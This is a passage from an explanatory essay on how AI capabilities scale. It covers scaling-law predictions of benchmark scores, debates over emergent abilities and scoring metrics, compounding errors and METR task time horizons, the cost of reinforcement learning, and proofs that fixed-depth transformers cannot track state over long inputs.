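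Their law has two steps. Within a family of models with the same training recipe, each underlying ability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The score on a particular task then follows an S-shaped curve in S:

S = θ · log(compute) + ν  and  score = σ(β · S + γ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's formula. The constants θ and ν express how efficiently the model family turns compute into ability, while β and γ depend on the task. By fitting the curve on weaker models, Ruan and colleagues could predict the scores of stronger ones, including on some tasks where other researchers had described scores as jumping unpredictably. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent (a model that takes a series of actions) from its scores on simpler tests. All of these models came before the reasoning models that began with o1, so we can't tell from this study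 whether the same curves held when training methods changed.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a more pessimistic result in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalyzed published data on 46 tasks and checked how often the score followed a straight line against loss after a standard transformation. It did for 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores sometimes got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no trend distinguishable from noise. Small changes in the set-up, such as the text used to measure loss, could also change the apparent trend.

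The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ruan and colleagues predicted scores from other scores and allowed S-shaped curves, while Lourie and colleagues required a straight line from loss. A task whose scores rise smoothly from chance to near-perfect along an S-shaped curve would be predictable by the first method but might not be by the second. The 39 percent therefore measures how often a straight line from loss works, not how many tasks can be predicted by some method. Still, a developer who knows a future model's loss exactly should not expect to use a straight line to predict its score on a task that matters.

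### Emergent abilities

The jumps in some of these scores started a long argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted test scores against training compute for several model families and gathered examples of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have.

Short arithmetic problems were among the clearest cases of sudden improvement. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost none right, even as training compute rose by several powers of ten. Accuracy then rose well above chance in the version with 13 billion parameters, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, showed a similar jump at about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much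 compute did far better.

Models within one of these families share nearly the same design and differ mainly in size and compute, so if the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic was real, scale produced it. But Wei and colleagues noted that the choice of score might partly explain such jumps. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where the usual score was still no better than chance.

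### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this observation into a general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. Suppose that a correct answer has 10 tokens, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors on different tokens are independent. If the examiner gives a point only when the whole answer is right, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself ten times:

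P(all correct) = p¹⁰

The chance of getting all ten tokens right is 11 percent when p = 0.80, 35 percent when p = 0.90, and 90 percent when p = 0.99. A model that improves from getting four tokens in five right to getting nearly all of them right therefore goes from a poor score to an excellent one.

A scaling law makes the effect clearer. The negative logarithm of p is the loss on one token, so suppose that it shrinks as a power of compute and halves with every tenfold increase. A model that starts at p = 0.5 then improves like this:

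| Compute | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token right | 50% | 71% | 84% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| All of 10 tokens right | 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 42% | 65% | 81% |
| All of 30 tokens right | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 7% | 27% | 52% |

A researcher who had only the three smallest models and a test with 30-token answers would probably report that the ability was absent. Even at 10 tokens, the smallest model gets one answer right in a thousand, and a test of 100 questions would most likely record zero. (The same multiplication of probabilities affects long tasks with many steps.)

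Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they replaced the all-or-nothing score with one that counts how many tokens would need changing to correct the answer, the jump mostly became a gradual improvement. When they kept the original score but used many more test questions, small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that was the source of many reported cases of emergence. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in it appeared under two scores, one that required the exact text and one that gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough score.

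Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different explanation, because the answer may be a single token. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.40, it scores nothing even after raising the right option's probability from 0.20 to 0.39. A further rise of 0.02 earns full credit. The Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, reflects both increases.

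### What the metric argument leaves open

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. Someone sending an invoice gets no benefit from a total with nine of its ten digits correct. For that person, the ability was missing in the small model and present in the large one. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that underlying performance improved gradually, which helps forecasters who know what to measure, but the practical change can still be sudden.

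The formula also holds only if errors are independent, and often they are not. For example, a small transformer studied by Bai and colleagues got 80 percent of digits right in four-digit multiplication but got stuck on the middle ones. The product has up to eight digits, so independent errors would have given about 0.8⁸, or 17 percent, fully correct answers, but the network got almost none. Partial credit was misleading in this case because it suggested good progress.

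Other jumps remain even with finer-grained scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of problems in English and Chinese. When they plotted scores against loss, the three sizes fell on roughly the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a large one with the same loss. On MMLU, school mathematics problems and their Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Improvement began at about the same loss when the researchers used the Brier score or the probability of the correct option.

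This is a serious problem for the view that harsh scoring explains every case. Finding another quantity that changes smoothly before the threshold would not show that the ability itself improves smoothly. Defenders of the view could probably find such a quantity, since the loss itself changes smoothly. The threshold of 2.2 depends on the study's text and way of counting tokens, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's values below 1. Du and colleagues also studied models that had only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning can break the link between loss and ability, as the three OpenAI models with nearly equal loss but very different index scores show.

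Chance can also produce jumps. Training starts from random parameter values, and developers usually train a large model only once. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small transformers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes these starting values and other random choices. They tested the models on longer sequences than those seen in training. At some sizes, most copies either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. The proportion that mostly succeeded changed gradually as the models grew.

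Suppose that 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent of copies succeed at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one copy at each size might well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. The average over many copies would rise smoothly, but no single model would have the average ability. Zhao and colleagues also report the effect on MMLU in groups of language models. Checking for it in the largest models would be very expensive, because it would mean repeating the whole training run several times.

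Some jumps can be partly predicted even while smaller models still score at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned such models on examples of the task. The jump then came at a smaller scale, and using more examples lowered that scale further. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to estimate where the jump would come without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is a short range, since generations of GPT models differed by a factor of 70. Still, small models that all scored at chance before fine-tuning differed in how close they were to gaining the ability.

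### A jump in research mathematics

One claim of a sudden ability in 2026 comes from Pachocki at OpenAI. The company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when, he says, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027.

thezvi accepts the account of events but questions what the loss had to do with it, since nearly everything about the models improves over time and any two improving things will be correlated. The metric argument gives another reason for caution. A proof with one false step is not a proof, so gradually fewer errors per step could lead to a sudden run of complete proofs. The company also moved from one model to the next without testing a series of sizes in between. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether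 the ability jumped at a particular loss, or how much of it came from scale and how much from changes in training.

How suddenly an ability appears doesn't show whether it needed a change in design. GPT-3's arithmetic jumped when its developers changed little except scale, and the jump on the index from GPT-4o to o1 came with a new training method and hardly any change in loss, yet the two jumps look alike on a graph of scores over time.

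A long run of failures can also mislead people about their cause. Wei and colleagues describe Word in Context, a test in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the design, because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that could read in both directions. Chinchilla, with more compute, also failed. Google then trained PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scored above chance. PaLM differed from GPT-3 in its data and some details of its architecture, but it was still a transformer that read only from left to right.

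## Capabilities whose requirements grow very fast

PaLM rose above chance on the Word in Context benchmark with about eight times the training compute of GPT-3, which Google could afford. Other improvements would take thousands or millions of times as much compute. More scale would eventually produce them without a change in design, but whether anyone achieves them depends on how fast the cost grows and how fast developers find more money or cheaper methods.

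### The scaling paradox

The scaling law from the first section shows how large these multiples can be. Let r stand for the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above the floor L₀:

r(C) = a·C^(−b)

Multiplying compute by m multiplies r by m^(−b). To halve r, m^(−b) has to equal 1/2, which gives

m = 2^(1/b)

The same method gives the multiple for any other reduction:

| Exponent b | Compute to cut r by 10% | Compute to halve r | Compute to cut r to a tenth |
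|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 times | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | 8.2 times | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. In his Forethought essay on scaling, Toby Ord points out that on their graph the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a million-fold. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable when the power is much above three. Ord calls it the paradox of scaling that progress looks impressive over time but dismal per unit of resources. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that developers have paid for one such halving, that the next would take another factor of a million, and that the one after that is "probably" out of the question.

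Ord thinks the later curve by Hoffmann and colleagues looks even worse, because it bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. But a floor, meaning a part of the loss that never shrinks, is enough to cause such a bend. A fit that allows for a floor also gives a larger exponent for the reducible loss, so the factor of a million is probably too pessimistic for that part.

Ord himself gives much of the reply to his argument. When the scaling laws appeared, training runs were so cheap that companies could pay for thousands of times more compute. Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these make effective compute grow twelvefold a year, which gives a thousand-fold increase in less than three years and a million-fold increase in about five and a half. Ord objects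 that better algorithms lower only the constant a, so the next halving takes as large a multiple of compute as the last. He is right, but with b at 0.05, twelvefold growth still removes 12 percent of the reducible loss each year while it lasts. Spending alone can't sustain that growth. At constant prices, a $100 million run would cost $100 trillion after a million-fold increase, which is close to a year's output of the world economy.

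OpenAI's published losses suggest that much of its models' improvement came from something other than raw compute. If the lowest achievable loss on the company's test text is 0.6, the reducible loss halved between GPT-4 and late 2026. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 and no change of method, that would have taken 2 × 10³¹ operations, 20,000 times as many as half of OpenAI's chips could have performed in three months of 2025. Either the exponent is larger on this text, that minimum is lower than 0.6, or better data and algorithms produced most of the improvement.

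Some evidence for better methods comes from Anthropic, where METR examined internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

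A small fall in loss can also be worth a lot of money. Customers pay for finished work, and the previous section showed how a slight improvement per token can turn a useless model into a useful one. Ord notes that revenue might grow faster than the compute bill, which would give each company a reason to invest as much as it can. A system able to do more than half of all human labour would earn back the cost of even a very wasteful training run. The scaling paradox therefore describes how much each improvement costs, but judging whether it is worth the cost requires a separate estimate of the benefits.

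### Rare knowledge

Average loss also doesn't show which errors remain. Common facts appear thousands of times in training data and rare ones hardly at all, so a model is likely to learn the rare ones last.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues studied this in models that connect images with text. People had credited these models with "zero-shot" ability, meaning they could recognise or draw things they had not been specifically trained on. The researchers took concepts from standard tests, such as bird species and aircraft types, and counted how many training examples both showed the concept in the image and named it in the caption. The recognition models' training sets held between 3 million and 400 million image-caption pairs. The researchers then compared the concept counts with the models' scores on 17 image classification datasets and two search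 datasets, and did the same for image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If, to use invented numbers, ten times as many examples added 15 percentage points, a concept that a model recognises 40 percent of the time after 100 examples would need 100,000 examples to reach 85 percent. A developer who gathers more web pages of the same kind would have to make the whole collection a thousand times larger, because the concept stays as rare as before.

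The study found a correlation in image models from before 2024, and that correlation may have more than one cause. Some rare concepts may be harder for reasons other than rarity, as with two aircraft that differ only in the shape of a window. It is also cheaper to collect or generate pictures of the rare aircraft, or to let the model use a search engine, than to enlarge everything. Adding a search engine is a change of design, like adding a calculator.

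Frequency in the training data may matter less for skills than for facts. In Sato's tests, it was almost unrelated to how accurately the largest Qwen2.5 model multiplied numbers. But a model cannot calculate the population of a particular village in 1931. Without a search tool, it generally has to have seen the figure often enough in training to remember it.

### Errors that compound

Long tasks seem to face a similar problem. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a model with accuracy p per step completes t steps with probability p^t, just as with the multi-token answers in the previous section. This probability falls to 50 percent at a length of

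H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at 50% success | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |

In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this calculation to argue against language models, counting each token as a step, and called such models "doomed" on his slide.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task. Improving accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 percent hardly changes scores on a benchmark of short questions, but it raises H from 69 steps to 138. The length of tasks that models complete can therefore grow rapidly even when progress on short tests seems to be levelling off.

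Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task that models could not fail for lack of knowledge or planning. The model's input included a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without a chain of thought.

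Every model except the smallest in each family was almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, the largest Qwen3, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink, though there were too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which the simple formula does not allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When the record contained errors, accuracy dropped, and greater size did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly tends to continue a record full of mistakes with more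 mistakes.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting old turns from the input also helped models that did not think first. In this experiment, increasing model size mostly fixed the weakness caused by long inputs, but self-conditioning went away only with a change in training or procedure.

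The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. When they had to answer directly, models with hundreds of billions of parameters managed six at most. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

Real tasks are harder than sums in that an agent has to choose its steps, and some choices are hard to undo. But they also give the agent more chance to recover from errors. A programmer who runs the code and sees it fail can go back and fix the mistake, so a single error need not ruin the task. LeCun's objection assumes that models can't recover in this way. For a model that can, the relevant number is the rate of uncorrected errors, which may be far lower than the rate of all errors.

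### Time horizons and half-lives

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, instead of by the number of steps. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI agent several times on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can do, not the time it spends on the task, which is usually less than a person would need.

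METR's first results, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which cut the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The switch also raised the horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 percent and for GPT-5 by 55 percent, so comparing horizons measured on different task sets can mislead.

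GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had one of at least 16 hours. That is 240 times as long, or about eight doublings. If the failure rate per minute of work had fallen only as fast as loss does with an exponent of 0.05, eight doublings would have taken about 10⁴⁸ times the compute. The exponent for loss clearly does not apply to long tasks, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, chains of thought and better tools for agents.

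Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to METR's data. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need. Its success rate would then decline like the radioactivity of a sample, with the 50 percent horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at a day's work half the time succeeds at two days' work a quarter of the time. The horizon T for any other success rate q follows from the 50 percent horizon:

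T(q) = T(50%) · ln(q) / ln(0.5)

An agent's horizon for 80 percent success is 0.32 times as long as its horizon for 50 percent success, and its horizon for 99 percent success is 1/69 as long. Ord estimated that, if horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did.

Measured horizons can test the model's prediction that an AI system's 80 percent horizon is about 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR found a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of over three hours. Its 50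 percent horizon is at least 16 hours, so the ratio is about 0.2 or lower. A ratio of 0.32 would put the 80 percent horizon at five hours or more.

All three ratios fall on the same side of the prediction, which is evidence against a constant failure rate. But each ratio is rough. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the estimates for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview come from different sets of tasks.

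In February 2026, Ord himself gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's analysis that adds one more number, k, to the success curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

With k equal to 1, the failure rate is constant. With k below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. As models improved over the years, λ grew, which lengthened every horizon, while k hardly changed. Applied to a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, the two versions give very different results:

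| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

The column for k = 0.6 is closer to the measured ratios, though Opus 4.5 is still odd. Its k is similar to that of other models, and Ord says he is puzzled. He also warns against relying on the bottom rows. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with k, and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

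A company that needs 99 percent reliability may still have to wait years after a model first succeeds at a task half the time, and nobody yet knows how many. The resource requirement R depends on reliability as well as task length, and it could be far higher for 99 percent reliability than for 50 percent.

### Do agents fail less as they go on?

If failure rates fall during a task, agents may be recovering from errors or settling into their work, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. About 25 percent of attempts fail in the first 10 minutes. Between minutes 100 and 110, fewer than 1 percent of the surviving attempts fail, because almost all the attempts at hard tasks have already failed. The overall failure rate falls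 steeply even though the rate within each task is constant.

Tasks of equal length do differ this much. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the kind of curve METR fits cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

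Zhao learns more by comparing repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task with the same risk per minute. In METR's newer data, a typical leading model was about as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a task only 1.4 times as long. Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than they would if the failure rate were constant, which fits a failure rate that rises during a task. Self-conditioning could cause such a rise.

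Another explanation is that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. METR's data can't distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't include any task at several lengths. The result is also weaker when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were actually timed on. AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this preprint, and independent researchers haven't confirmed it yet. The preprint does show that Ord's falling rate and his original constant rate are both still possible within individual tasks.

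Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked valid human timings for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They also estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time does not mean that AI's ability to handle difficult tasks improves steadily.

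The trend changes little even if the timings contain considerable error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried different ways of handling the timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

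METR's tasks are also neater than most work, since they have clear instructions and a program can score the results. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

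*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend in METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than the trend predicts. Five months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff gave the models harder work. Still, an eight-hour task evidently requires far fewer resources if it has an automatic test.

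### What reinforcement learning costs

Reinforcement learning has helped models complete much longer tasks, and it works best where a program can check the answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that it also requires steep increases in compute. He compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On one, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy on competition mathematics from about 20 to 80 percent. On the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Both lines are nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, and the second is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

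A later chart for o3 is consistent with this. Accuracy on a similar test rose from about 26 to 88 percent as the compute for reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. o3 used about ten times as much of this training as o1, which helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning gives the model little information to learn from. The model may write thousands of tokens for a single score, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. Ord estimates that a unit of compute spent this way yields less than a ten-thousandth of the information that pretraining yields. (People also learn from trial and error, apparently with far fewer attempts.)

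The early gains nevertheless added little to the cost of training, because companies started with almost no reinforcement learning. Suppose it adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining. Using ten times as much raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, or about 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in 2025. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the original. He expected one or two more cheap improvements and then mostly gains from longer chains of thought, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

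Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but disputes how long the problem will last. Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. The slope also depends on the training method, and in one smaller-scale comparison a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning for o1 and o3, because it cost so little.

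Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls about five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 did as well with 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If costs fall tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. This evidence covers only abilities that some model already has, so it doesn't show that the next ability will be affordable. Epoch AI also concedes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle.

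One part of Ord's argument is out of date. He wrote in November 2025 that pretraining had stalled, so further progress would have to come from reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. Pretraining loss at OpenAI has since fallen much faster than before, so developers did not have to rely on reinforcement learning alone for the next improvement. His estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning needs may still be roughly right for the methods of 2024 and 2025.

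Besides reducing the compute needed, better methods may raise the highest score a model can reach. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of doing reinforcement learning. They fitted S-shaped curves, which level off at a ceiling as compute grows. Some choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. If those curves hold at larger scale, a developer who needs a score above one method's ceiling can't reach it with more of the same training.

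## Limits set by a model's design

Khatri and colleagues estimated the ceilings for reinforcement learning by fitting curves to experiments, so larger experiments could still change those estimates. For some tasks, computer scientists have proved, under certain assumptions, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do the task for inputs of every length if it has to answer straight away, however much data it trains on. This is a design limit in the strict sense, where the resource requirement R is infinite.

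### A fixed number of steps

A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes the numbers that the layer below computed for that token and the tokens before it, and produces new numbers for the layer above. It processes every token in the input at the same time. Results never flow back down the stack during a pass, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. A longer input adds calculations, but they run in parallel, so the model applies the same number of sequential steps to a list of ten thousand instructions as to a list of ten.

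An older design, the recurrent neural network, reads one token at a time and carries a set of numbers, called its state, from each token to the next, so the number of steps grows with the input. But the computer has to finish each token before starting the next, which makes training slow. A transformer can process a whole training passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suggest that the transformer's limits come from this parallelism, and that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. They also mention that such limits might help a network learn by narrowing what it can represent, but they have no evidence for this.

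### Parallel circuits and the class TC⁰

Theorists study what a transformer can compute in a fixed number of steps by comparing it with a circuit. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs a zero or a one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs a one if at least k of its inputs are ones. With k = 3 and the inputs 110011, it outputs a one because four of the inputs are ones.

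A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length. TC⁰ is the class of tasks that a family of threshold circuits can do when depth stays the same for all input lengths and size grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. With enough processors working in parallel, a task in TC⁰ takes a fixed number of steps for inputs of any length. Adding and multiplying whole numbers are both in TC⁰.

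Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every task a transformer can do in one pass is in TC⁰. They assumed that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to record a token's position. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, which is stricter for long inputs. Later work has tried many variations on the architecture, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

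### Tracking five cups

Suppose that five cups stand in a row, coloured red, blue, green, yellow and white, and someone swaps them according to a list:

| Swap | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | red, blue, green, yellow, white |
| Positions 1 and 2 | blue, red, green, yellow, white |
| Positions 2 and 5 | blue, white, green, yellow, red |
| Positions 3 and 5 | blue, white, red, yellow, green |

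The red cup ends up in position 3. If the last two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up in position 5. A person can track the cups through any number of swaps by remembering the current order of the cups and updating it after each swap. There are only 120 possible orders, so the task needs very little memory. A recurrent network can do it in the same way.

Some tasks of this type have a shortcut. To find out whether a light is on after a thousand instructions, some of which flip its switch, you only need to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. The order doesn't matter, and threshold gates can count well. But nobody has found a shortcut of fixed depth for five cups, and there is a good reason to think none exists.

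*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains the reason with a theorem from 1989. NC¹ is the class of tasks that circuits can do when each gate has only a few inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The theorem shows that tracking five objects is as hard as any task in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could track five objects, they could do everything in NC¹ and the two classes would be the same. The limit on transformers therefore depends on the conjecture that the classes differ, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Nobody has even proved that there is a task outside TC⁰ that a computer can do in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of the input length).

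State tracking means keeping track of a state that changes with each new piece of information, and it is common in ordinary work. Merrill and colleagues show that following the variables in a Python program, or who holds which coin in a story, can involve the same problem as the cups. They prove the same for following a chess position when each move is written as only a starting square and a destination. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the position easier to follow. One published test of tracking objects in text is easier than the cups.

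Merrill and colleagues also trained several kinds of network on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90 percent accuracy. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and so did two state-space models, a newer design that carries a state from token to token but updates it simply enough to run in parallel. A recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested, as did a modified state-space model whose update depended more fully on each new token. A fairly small change in design therefore removed the need for more layers, although the researchers leave open whether the modified version would work well as a large language model.

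### Why deeper models reach longer lists

Extra layers help because swaps can be merged in pairs. In the first round, a network can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while also combining 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. Each later round merges neighbouring results, which halves the number again. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can carry out this method on a list of n items if its number of layers is

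4·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, the 32 layers of a small Llama 3.1 model are enough for 64 items, and the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter version are enough for about 260,000. The formula guarantees these lengths, but a better method might handle longer ones.

Adding layers to a transformer extends the length of sequence it can track far more than widening the layers does. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements and measured how far into a sequence each one stayed at least 95 percent accurate. With the width fixed at 512, the fitted length rises from about 23 items at 6 layers to about 310 at 24, doubling with roughly every five extra layers. With the depth fixed at 6 layers, each doubling of the width adds only about seven items. If that trend continued, a 6-layer network would need a width of several hundred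 trillion to match the 24-layer one. The experiment covered widths only up to 1,024, so this figure only illustrates how steeply the required width grows.

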